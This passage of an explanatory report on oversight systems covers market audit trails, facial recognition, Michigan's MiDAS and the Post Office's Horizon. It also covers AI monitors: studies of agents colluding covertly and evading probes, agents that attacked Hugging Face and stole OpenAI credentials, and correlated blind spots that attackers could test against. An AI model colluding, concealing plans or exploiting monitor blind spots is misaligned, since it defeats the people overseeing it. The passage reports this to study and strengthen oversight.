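US financial regulators already have a pooled record of trading by people and machines, called the Consolidated Audit Trail. The "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010 prompted its creation. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points that day and regained most of the loss the same afternoon. Human traders and algorithms had both taken part, on many exchanges, and regulators had to piece together records from separate systems. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the regulator for futures markets needed almost five months to publish a full account.

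In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body to build a shared database, and brokers began reporting to it in 2020. The database tracks each order for US shares and options from when a broker receives it until it is executed or cancelled, and it takes in hundreds of billions of records on a typical day. Brokers have until the next morning to report, so regulators can use the database to help reconstruct a crash but not to stop one.

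The trail can reveal some patterns that no single broker could see. When GameStop's share price soared in January 2021, SEC staff used the trail to count the accounts trading the stock each day. The number rose from fewer than 10,000 to almost 900,000 within the month. Although the records are pooled, the SEC and the exchanges can each run their own searches, so they don't have to rely on a single judgement.

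It has cost far more than its planners expected. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, the estimated cost of running the central database was about $37 million to $55 million a year. The budget for 2025 was close to $250 million, not counting what brokers spend on reporting.

Critics also object that the trail lets the government examine the trades of millions of people whom nobody suspects of anything. In 2024 a group of investors sued, arguing that this was an unconstitutional search. The SEC had already stopped collecting Social Security numbers in 2020, and in February 2025 it told brokers that they no longer had to report customers' names, addresses and years of birth. Each customer still has a code that links their trades at different brokers, so regulators can still spot a scheme split between two brokers, but they have to ask a broker who is behind it. This simple change keeps much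 of the benefit of pooling while protecting some privacy.

In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's arrangement for splitting the trail's cost between exchanges and brokers, and the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, ordered a review of the whole system. The trail was still running at the start of 2026, but its funding and contents were unsettled.

### Detecting collusion among agents

Market regulators also use pooled data to look for collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes how electricity regulators check for prices that bunch together and for suppliers that hold back capacity at the same time. Investigators then look more closely at the cases that stand out. Some newer methods still work when only a few bidders are colluding, which addresses the dilution problem in the example of the 400 agents.

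Overseers of AI agents may need similar methods. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation in which pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating. An overseer could read each program's log and find no agreement, because the only evidence is in the pattern of prices.

When agents do communicate, they may hide what they are planning, so some researchers look inside the models instead. They use probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally). *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) combines probe readings from several agents to find groups that are colluding. Its main results come from groups of four agents, two of them colluding. The probes worked only partly when agents colluded without being instructed to.

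Mohsin and Rahman tested what such probes detect. They had groups of three to eight copies of a small model discuss a case for four rounds and then vote. In some groups, some agents had secret instructions to steer the others towards the worse option. In earlier tests, only the colluding agents had been told to collude, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction alone. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction but refused to follow it.

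Mohsin and Rahman measured the results with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen colluder higher than a randomly chosen innocent agent. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. A published probe scored 0.46 at telling colluders from refusers. Their rebuilt version of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. Their own best probe scored 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model was processing.

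Two of their other results suggest that probes can still be useful. When they let agents choose whether to collude and trained a probe on those choices, the probe scored 0.73 even without the instruction. It caught 45% of attempts at a false alarm rate of 1%, which is too weak for an overseer to rely on alone. When they trained the goal of colluding into the model, so that no instruction was needed, the probes identified the colluders almost perfectly, scoring 0.995.

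Reading the conversation worked much worse. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder argued for the worse option in public before the vote. Even a detector that knew every agent's public position in every round caught only 5% of attempts at a 1% false alarm rate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote tens of thousands of messages about their plans, but the colluders in these experiments were much more discreet. An overseer that catches agents like the attackers could easily miss the colluders. Probes require access to a model's internals, which a company that rents its agents from a supplier usually doesn't have.

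Another approach is to compare the internal states of different agents. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (2026) describes a way to turn an agent's activations into a list of words the model is disposed to say. In 70% of the runs with collusion, the two colluders shared concepts such as concealment or remorse that no other agent in the group had, compared with 8% of the runs without collusion. But these colluders were also following instructions, which may account for some of the difference. The method also assumes that honest agents are interchangeable. When agents had different roles, it scored 0.519, close to guessing, while an ordinary probe scored 0.729. This is a serious limitation because most companies give their agents different jobs.

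Better detectors would still have to distinguish collusion from useful cooperation, which Idowu and colleagues list as an open problem. The rebuilt detector that flagged most of the refusers in Mohsin and Rahman's experiments also flagged 76% of agents that were coordinating honestly. OpenAI had trained its models to work together through an approved tool, and it believes this training led them to improvise message boards. To tell collusion from cooperation, an overseer would need to know which channels the agents were allowed to use and what they were allowed to share.

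## From an alarm to a decision

Someone has to choose the threshold at which an overseer raises an alarm. Lowering it catches more real cases but also flags more innocent ones. Only a better detector can reduce both missed cases and false alarms.

### Why most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose an overseer watches one million people and agents, of which 100 are real cases. It catches 99% of the real cases and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 99 real cases and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent ones, so fewer than 1% of its 10,098 alarms are real. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to review, reviewing them all takes about 2,500 hours, which is more than a year's work for one person.

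In general, if *b* is the base rate, *h* is the share of real cases the overseer catches and *f* is the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *h* is close to 1 and real cases are rare, the share of alarms that are real is roughly *b*/(*b* + *f*), so about half are real when the false alarm rate equals the base rate. The base rate in this example is 0.01%. If the false alarm rate were also 0.01% and the overseer still caught 99 real cases, there would be about 100 false alarms, and the reviews would take 50 hours.

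The overseer can't get there just by raising the threshold, because it would then miss more real cases. Suppose scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for innocent cases and 4.65 for real ones. The first row of this table is the original example, and the other rows show the same detector with higher thresholds.

| Threshold | False alarm rate | Real cases caught (of 100) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Hours of review |
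|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% | 2,500 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 94 | 1,000 | 9% | 270 |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 82 | 100 | 45% | 46 |
| 4.26 | 0.001% | 65 | 10 | 87% | 19 |

The best threshold depends on what happens after an alarm. Suppose each real case costs a company $10,000 if nobody stops it, and a review costs $15. A review is worth its cost if the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.15%, which it does even in the first row. But if freezing an innocent customer's account does $2,000 of harm, the company should freeze an account only when that chance exceeds about 17%, which it doesn't in the first two rows.

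This assumes that reviewers recognise every real case they see. In practice they may miss more when real cases are rarer, as volunteers did in the luggage experiment by Wolfe and colleagues. If reviewers missed cases at the same rates as those volunteers, they would find about 69 real cases with the lowest threshold (missing 30%) and 76 with a threshold of 3.72 (missing 7%). Reviewing alarms isn't the same task as searching pictures, but the example shows that an overseer can catch fewer real cases by raising more alarms.

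### Facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police runs a facial recognition system with a very low false alarm rate. Cameras scan the faces of passersby, and software compares each face with a watchlist that has grown from about 17,000 people to more than 18,000 during 2026. If the similarity score reaches the threshold, now 0.64, an officer looks at the match and decides whether to stop the person.

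The Metropolitan Police's newest annual report on live facial recognition covers September 2024 to September 2025. In that period, the force scanned more than three million faces and made 962 arrests (Metropolitan Police, *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*, 2025). Ten people triggered false alerts, which the Met presents as an error rate of 0.0003%. Officers didn't stop four of them and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

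The Metropolitan Police calculates the error rate of its live facial recognition by dividing false alerts by all the faces it scanned. Its *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists nine alerts, one of them false, among 7,720 faces scanned in Croydon on 9 January. The Met gives the error rate as 0.01%, but 11% of the alerts were false. The Met's figure is useful to someone deciding whether to walk down the street, but an officer deciding whether to stop someone needs to know what share of alerts are false.

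That share is also low across the year. South East Londoner, a local news site, puts it at 0.56% in 2025, down from 87.5% in 2020. The Met's rows for 2026 add up to 17 false alerts among roughly 2,900 by mid-October, or about 0.6%. The Met labels about 50 other alerts "true" but "unconfirmed", and none "false" but unconfirmed. Even if those 50 or so were all wrong, the share would be only about 2.3%. Some rows don't add up, however. One for Bromley in September shows seven alerts but counts none as true or false.

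The record doesn't count people on the watchlist who walked past without triggering an alert, so it doesn't show the miss rate. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the Met's software in 2023, using volunteers whose faces were on the list. With a threshold of 0.6 and a watchlist of 10,000, the software caught 89% of them and had a false alarm rate of 0.017%. At that rate, three million faces would produce about 500 false alerts instead of ten. The higher threshold probably explains part of the difference, but probably also makes the software miss more people.

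The false alerts may also fall unevenly. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged were black. The Met replies that the sample is very small and the imbalance isn't statistically significant. But if 40% of the people who walked past were black, an imbalance this large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. That share would have to be at least about half for the imbalance not to be significant by the usual standard. The software could still be equally accurate for everyone, because a watchlist with more black faces gives black passers-by more chances of a false match.

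An alert can also be correct without giving the police a reason to arrest anyone. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) gives figures for 2025: officers stopped 925 people without taking further action and arrested 1,130. Garbett is a Green member of the London Assembly who wants the Met to stop using the technology. Some of the stops that led to no further action may still be useful, since the watchlist includes people under court restrictions. In *On London’s streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (The Straits Times), the Met's head of facial recognition describes a convicted paedophile, now back in prison, whom the system picked out as he walked hand in hand with an eight-year-old girl.

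Where the cameras are also affects how useful the alerts are. During a six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon, the Met scanned 470,000 faces and made 173 arrests, with one false alert, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*. London's rail police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a trial that cost £320,000. They also had one false match but made no arrests directly from the system, as Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*.

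### Fraud penalties in Michigan

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for fraudulent benefit claims. MiDAS followed fixed rules rather than using a language model, and in many cases the agency let it penalize people it suspected of fraud without human review.

One of MiDAS's methods was to compare people's claims with the wages their employers had reported. Employers reported wages by quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over the weeks. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job and truthfully claimed benefits for the other seven weeks. Spread over 13 weeks, the wages come to about $460 a week, so the person seems to have been working while claiming to have no income.

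A federal appeals court described what happened next in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account that people had stopped checking once their benefits ended. One question was whether they had intentionally provided false information. If they didn't answer within ten days, MiDAS automatically found that they had committed fraud. The agency could then demand the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

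The state later re-examined the fraud findings up to August 2015, and Robert Charette reported the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. MiDAS had decided 40,195 cases on its own, and 85% of its findings were wrong. Staff had played some part in another 22,589 cases, and 44% of those findings were wrong. In some of the wrongly decided cases, the agency may still have paid too much by mistake, but the claimant hadn't committed fraud. Michigan's highest court ruled in 2022 that victims could sue the state for damages, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

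Judging by the 44%, human involvement seems to have helped, but not nearly enough. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so review might not explain the whole gap.

London's officers can usually check whether an alert is correct within minutes by asking the person for identification. Michigan had no such check, and errors built up for almost two years. An AI overseer that looks for sabotage or collusion is closer to Michigan's situation, because a reviewer may read an agent's whole transcript and still not know whether the agent did anything wrong.

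### What happens after a flag

A large overseer can't send every alarm to a person, so it needs triage, which means sorting alarms by how likely they are to be real and how serious they are. Suppose a second AI reader checks the 10,098 alarms in the first example and passes on 95% of the real cases and 2% of the false ones. Human reviewers then get about 94 real cases and 200 false ones, so almost a third of what they see is real, and the review takes about 73 hours instead of 2,500. This works only if the second reader makes different mistakes from the first. A copy of the first model may flag the same innocent cases.

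Human review can also fail when the evidence is clear. In February 2024 the Met's system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with someone on the watchlist. Officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents, South East Londoner reports. Thompson and the campaign group Big Brother Watch challenged the Met's use of the technology in court and lost in April 2026. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* says trained officers review every alert before anyone acts. But Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the data protection regulator found the Met doesn't refresh this training or officially record who has completed it.

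Police also use facial recognition after the event, to search photo databases for a suspect's face. Inspectors found that investigators didn't always look for other evidence before acting on a match. A match doesn't count as legal evidence of identity, but Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that about a third of surveyed officers were wrong or unsure about this.

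A reviewer who reaches the right conclusion also needs the power to act on it. Passi and Singh list four things people need to oversee an agent: knowledge of what it can do, a view of what it is doing, control over it, and enough time to intervene. A pause button provides only some control, and they argue that a reviewer without the rest is there mainly to take the blame.

The last stage is an appeal, which requires people to know they were flagged. Many of Michigan's claimants never saw the questionnaire. In London, the police don't have to record that they stopped someone, so a person who wants to complain may have no proof that it happened.

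A penalty may remain even after the person is cleared. In 2022 Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* that a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse asked for pictures. Google's software flagged the photos as child abuse. Google also used human reviewers, who could see the photos but not the nurse's request. The company closed the father's account, which held his email, phone number and years of photos. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account.

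### OpenAI's rules for alarms and pauses

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in describes a more specific procedure for the company's research systems. AI monitors read the agents' chains of thought and tool use for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage and similar behaviour. When a monitor finds something worrying, OpenAI aims to notify its security and research staff within 30 minutes.

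The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour, and these staff can end the experiment. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

The main change under the new rule is that a test pauses when staff are unsure, and whoever wants it to continue has to prove the alarm wrong. On 27 June, the test went on because the people on call saw no need to stop it.

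The attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July shows what difference this could make. If the 12:03 alert had paged someone at once, the new rule would have required a pause by about 12:35, five hours before staff began stopping the tests. According to OpenAI's timeline, at about 14:43 the agents stole the credentials that let them read the company's stored secrets.

But the alert was about unusual activity by accounts in a shared internal service. Staff linked it to the hacking tests only later, so at 12:35 they might not have known what to pause. OpenAI is therefore building tools that can find and halt tests according to the type of agent, task or workload. It also plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. Otherwise, a team with the right evidence could still spend the 30 minutes looking for someone with permission to act.

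### Why people dismiss real alarms

Dismissing an alarm is often reasonable. If 99 out of 100 alarms are false, a reviewer who dismisses every one will be right 99% of the time. In a 2006 review of studies, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of hospital software's warnings about dangerous prescriptions. Many of the warnings were irrelevant to the patient, but doctors who get used to overriding warnings can also override an important one.

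A real alarm can also have an innocent explanation. OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test when they scanned the internal network, so scanning may have looked like part of the job. An overseer of security researchers, fraud investigators or auditors will often face this problem, because their ordinary work resembles the misconduct it is looking for.

A team that pauses a test loses time immediately, and everyone knows who made the decision. If the team continues, the harm may never happen, or may fall on another company. This is a reason to set the rule for pausing in advance, as OpenAI has now done, rather than leave the decision to the people whose work would stop.

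### Letting the overseer act alone

Some of these problems would disappear if the overseer could act without waiting for a person. In 2013 thieves broke into the payment systems of Target, an American retailer, and stole about 40 million card numbers. *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported in 2014 that Target's security software had detected the malware and raised alarms before the thieves began to move the data out. The software could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had switched that option off, and the staff who saw the alarms didn't act in time.

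Automatic systems can also act faster than any person could. During the Flash Crash of 2010, a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in a major stock index future for five seconds. Prices stabilised soon after trading resumed. A person would probably have needed more than five seconds just to understand what was happening. The exchange also risked little, since a mistaken halt would have delayed traders by only five seconds.

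The main argument against automatic action is that a single mistake can affect a huge number of cases before anyone notices, as happened in Michigan. Attackers can also exploit automatic action. Some websites lock an account after several failed logins, so a stranger can shut someone out by entering wrong passwords on purpose. Similarly, anyone who can make an innocent agent look suspicious could get an automatic overseer to shut it down.

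One compromise is to put another check before the action. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a mode in which a second model reviews any action that needs special permission and either blocks it or asks the user. In early experiments, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each tested run from the Hugging Face attack. It would still have missed some, and asking the user brings back the delay and the risk that people approve without looking.

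How much this matters depends on whether the overseer is stopping a machine or penalising a person. Anthropic's monitor blocked more than 21,000 actions in August 2026. If half of them were harmless, the agents lost some time and tried something else. If an overseer had wrongly frozen the bank accounts of 10,500 people, some of them would have missed rent payments, and unfreezing the accounts later wouldn't undo that.

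Stopping a machine can still hurt people. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, and pausing an agent that pays benefits delays the payments. At the insurance company in the first example, the agent was using the claims handler's login, so blocking the account would also have locked her out of her work. If the agent had had its own login, the company could have stopped it without blocking hers.

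Some measures against people are also mild, such as holding a suspicious payment for an hour. An overseer could reasonably do this on its own if the hold ended automatically unless a person extended it. Without that limit, the hold would last longer whenever reviewers fell behind, and so become a penalty.

OpenAI and Michigan both let an alarm stand unless someone refuted it in time. When OpenAI pauses a test by mistake, it loses some computing time and can start again. Michigan put the burden of proof on people who often didn't know they were under suspicion, and took their wages when they failed to reply.

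## Relying on one system's judgement

Replacing many judges with one equally accurate judge changes how mistakes are distributed, but not their average number. Suppose a hundred companies each face one attempted data theft, and any monitor misses 5% of these. If each company has its own monitor and the monitors err independently, about five thefts succeed, and there is only about a 1% chance that more than ten do. If all the companies use copies of one monitor and the thieves all use the same method, the average is still five, but there is a 95% chance that every theft fails and a 5% chance that every theft succeeds.

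Police, insurers and security firms can probably cope with five thefts at once, but not with a hundred. Real thieves also choose their methods deliberately. A thief who can buy the same monitor can test methods until one gets past it, and that method will then work at all hundred companies.

Relying on one system also concentrates false alarms on the same people. Suppose a million honest people each apply for an account at ten banks, and each bank's software wrongly marks 1% of them as likely fraudsters. That makes 100,000 false alarms. If the banks' errors are independent, the alarms fall on about 96,000 different people, nearly all of whom can open an account at another bank. If the banks all use the same AI system, they turn away the same 10,000 people, who can't open an account at any of the ten.

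### Rejected everywhere

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) call this "outcome homogenization" in *Picking on the Same Person*. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if the decision-makers failed people independently. For two of the banks in the example, the expected share is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. If both banks use the same judge, the actual share is 1%, so the measure is 100.

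The paper's main example is hiring, where around 700 companies, including more than 30 of America's hundred largest, relied on a single vendor, HireVue, for software that screens applicants. The paper also tests whether systems that only share components fail the same people. In its experiments, models trained on the same data reliably did. Building different systems on the same large pretrained model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers adapted the model to each task. If two companies adapt one AI model into separate overseers, the overseers' judgements might therefore be very similar or fairly different, and the companies would have to test them to find out.

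*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated such a job market with real résumés. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked people at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a set of 20, around 20% got none. Some of that 20% may have been poor candidates whom any sensible firm would reject.

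Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the worry about exclusion is mostly mistaken. If there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will end up without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm, though sharing one changes which ten. A candidate the first employer passes over can still be the second employer's top remaining choice, even if both use the same list. Sharing an algorithm can even help applicants. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, those who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted when all firms used the same model.

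This is a good reply about jobs, but it doesn't apply well to an overseer. Hedden and Raghavan accept that the arrangement affects how many people are excluded if each firm takes everyone who scores above a fixed threshold. They set that case aside because the number of jobs would then change too. But an overseer usually works with such a threshold. There is no fixed number of bank accounts or clean security records to hand out, so a bank that wrongly turns away an honest customer doesn't make room for another.

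### When a better judge makes the group worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing a judge is not always worthwhile, even when the shared judge is more accurate than the ones it replaces and nothing unusual happens.

In one model, two employers each hire one person. Each employer ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The employers hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list. Under two fairly mild conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both employers would choose, even though both would do better if neither used it.

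Suppose human evaluators rank three candidates, and each pair they put in the wrong order makes a ranking half as likely. A human evaluator then ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time. A slightly more accurate algorithm, for which each wrongly ordered pair multiplies a ranking's probability by 0.45 instead of 0.5, does so 61% of the time. If two employers use separate human evaluators, one of them hires the best candidate 88.4% of the time. If they share the algorithm, the figure falls to 87.7%, because both employers miss her when the algorithm ranks her last, whereas a second evaluator might have noticed her.

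If the best candidate is worth three times as much as the second, and the third is worth nothing, each employer still does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does. The total loss in this example is only about 0.2%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a limit on how large such losses can be in a related hiring market and concludes that they don't seem to be a grave risk there.

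The losses could be larger in monitoring if companies warn each other about attacks. Suppose the same attacker targets two companies. Each company's human team would notice the attack 90% of the time, and an AI monitor would notice it 95% of the time. With separate human teams, at least one company notices 99% of the time and can warn the other. If both companies switch to the same AI monitor, the figure falls to 95%, because an attack the monitor misses at one company is also missed at the other. A company that looks only at its own detection rate would still see the switch as an improvement.

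### Two monitors that miss the same cases

The 99% in that example depends on the teams making independent mistakes. The idea that a second monitor will catch what the first one misses depends on the same assumption.

Suppose two monitors each miss 5% of real cases. If their errors are independent, both miss 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. In general, if each has a miss rate of *p* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share that both miss is

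*ρp* + (1 − *ρ*)*p*².

If two monitors each miss 5% of real cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both will miss about 260 out of 10,000 real cases, compared with 25 if their errors were independent. It is as if the second monitor copied the first monitor's judgement in half of cases and judged independently in the rest. When the first monitor misses a case, the second catches it less than half of the time, rather than 95% of the time.

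Adding monitors doesn't necessarily solve this. If half of each monitor's judgement is common to all of them, even a hundred monitors will together miss about 2.5% of cases.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models on existing tests. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On another set, mostly with nine wrong answers per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

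Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in the same band. Their measure subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, so two models don't count as similar just because both are usually right. The AI judges in the study also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, so an AI overseer may be lenient towards models like itself.

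These studies used older models, but newer ones show the same pattern. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A panel of *k* judges with average correlation *ρ* carries about as much information as

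*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges, which is 2.2 for this panel. With the same correlation, a panel of any size would be worth fewer than 2.6. If the nine models had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three of the strongest current models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different company. Each model chose the better of two answers 91% to 93% of the time. The correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. At that correlation, the two monitors in the example would both miss 2.9% of cases. The strong models' errors had a correlation of only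 0.07 with those of much smaller, freely available models, but the smaller models were wrong about a third of the time.

Different kinds of judges may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with Jev, a cheaper and faster type of AI judge. The language models repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors.

### How much of the agreement is real

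In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that figures like these depend heavily on what one counts as independent. Two students who never meet will fail many of the same exam questions because some questions are hard. When Jo and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each question in the data that Kim and colleagues had used, most of the extra agreement disappeared, and some of it reversed.

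But Jo and colleagues also found that adjusting for question difficulty can hide real similarity between models. Difficulty has to be estimated from the models' own answers, so if all the models share a blind spot, the questions in it just look hard. When the researchers looked only at OpenAI's models, the errors seemed unrelated, and the similarity appeared only once they added models from other companies.

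Other evidence suggests difficulty isn't the whole explanation. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about each item, and this accounted for only 7% of the panel's shortfall on his main test, or 13.5% with finer categories. Hossain and colleagues measured it by how well the smaller models did, and adjusting for it hardly changed the correlation between the strong models. But this adjustment could easily miss something, because the questions that are hard for a small model may not be the ones that are hard for a strong model.

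If a company's two monitors both miss a theft, the thief gets away whatever the reason, but the company needs to know the reason to choose a fix. A monitor trained differently could help if the two share a quirk, but if the log doesn't contain enough evidence, the company needs better records.

A more serious problem with the 0.56 figure is that some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which would make every good judge seem wrong on the same questions. Suppose 5% of the key is wrong, and the judges independently make real mistakes on 3% of the questions. Each judge would then seem wrong 7.7% of the time, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.59, close to Hossain and colleagues' figure. They found that corrupting the answer key made little difference to their results for a panel of smaller models, but those models were wrong so often that a few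 bad answers in the key wouldn't matter much.

None of these studies tested monitors that read logs for signs of theft or sabotage. A correlation of 0.5 between two AI monitors is plausible, but a company that wants to rely on two should measure how often both miss the same planted cases rather than multiply their separate miss rates.

### People who follow the machine

People who see a machine's verdict first tend to follow it, so a human reviewer may not provide independent judgement.

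Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, gives the results:

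| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If an overseer made 100 mistakes and its reviewers behaved like these radiologists, the least experienced reviewers would correct about 20 and the most experienced about 45. Reviewers who judged independently and were right 80% of the time would correct about 80.

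The experiment probably overstates how much the radiologists' accuracy fell. They never rated mammograms without suggestions, so the correct suggestions may have raised the accuracy in the first column above what the radiologists could achieve alone. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, far more often than anyone would accept from a working system. It's not obvious which way this biases the result. Radiologists might learn to distrust such a bad system, or they might trust a better one even more.

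*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares how nine readers rated brain scans with and without AI, a comparison the mammogram study lacks. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63% when they worked alone. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the results suggest that expertise can protect people from following the AI's errors.

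People may lose their expertise if a machine does most of the work. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres started using AI to point out growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

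This was an observational study, so something other than lost skill may explain the fall. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the centres were doing more colonoscopies, which could have left doctors with less time for each. In procedures with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also lower than before. If lost skill were the only change, one might expect the AI to have made up for it. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures, though doctors might become less attentive that quickly.

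AI may also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned colonoscopy with AI later did better on quality measures than those who had learned without it. The study compared only six doctors, so individual talent could account for the difference.

People who review an overseer's alarms are probably more likely to lose skill than these doctors, who were still doing whole colonoscopies themselves. A security analyst who reads only the log entries an overseer flags never sees the ordinary entries around them and gets no practice at finding what the overseer missed. If the company later suspects that the overseer has a blind spot, it may have nobody left who can look for it unaided.

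### The Post Office and Horizon

In 1999, the British Post Office began equipping its branches with Horizon, an accounting system built by the company now known as Fujitsu. The sub-postmasters who ran the branches were mostly self-employed, and the Post Office held them responsible for any money that Horizon recorded as missing.

Horizon had faults that could make it show shortfalls when no money was missing. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in a Hampshire village, called the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000. She followed its instructions, and the figure doubled. She later pleaded guilty to false accounting because she feared going to prison for theft. Like many others, she had been led to believe that nobody else was having such problems.

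Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters in cases that relied on Horizon's records. The Post Office brought about 700 of these prosecutions. Until 2000, English law required prosecutors who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament abolished that rule, and courts then presumed that a computer was reliable unless there was evidence that it wasn't. Sub-postmasters had no access to Horizon's error logs, so they would have found it very hard to produce such evidence.

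In 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon contained bugs that could cause shortfalls. The judge compared the Post Office's insistence that the system was reliable to maintaining that the earth is flat. In 2024 Parliament passed a law overturning most of the remaining convictions.

Horizon's records may have seemed convincing because most of them were correct. Suppose a fault produced a false shortfall in one monthly account in 10,000. The Post Office could then truthfully tell a court that the accounts were 99.99% reliable. But with 14,000 branches, there would be about 17 false shortfalls a year, or about 250 over 15 years. A court needed to know how many of the shortfalls that led to prosecution came from faults, which can't be worked out from the overall reliability rate.

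The sub-postmasters' accounts were also much stronger evidence together than separately. One person who blames the computer may well be lying, but hundreds of people who don't know each other and describe the same unexplained shortfalls probably aren't. The Post Office had all the complaints but treated them case by case. Anyone who runs an overseer should pool the complaints against it as carefully as the overseer pools the records of the people it watches.

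Horizon wasn't an AI system, and no one was convicted because of software faults alone. The Post Office was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, and it failed to disclose problems that it and Fujitsu knew about. With a separate prosecutor, or an obligation to give the defence the error logs, the same software would probably have done much less damage. Michigan's MiDAS also wrongly accused a huge number of people, but it often made the finding itself, while in Britain people made every decision and still deferred to Horizon's records.

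### The CrowdStrike outage

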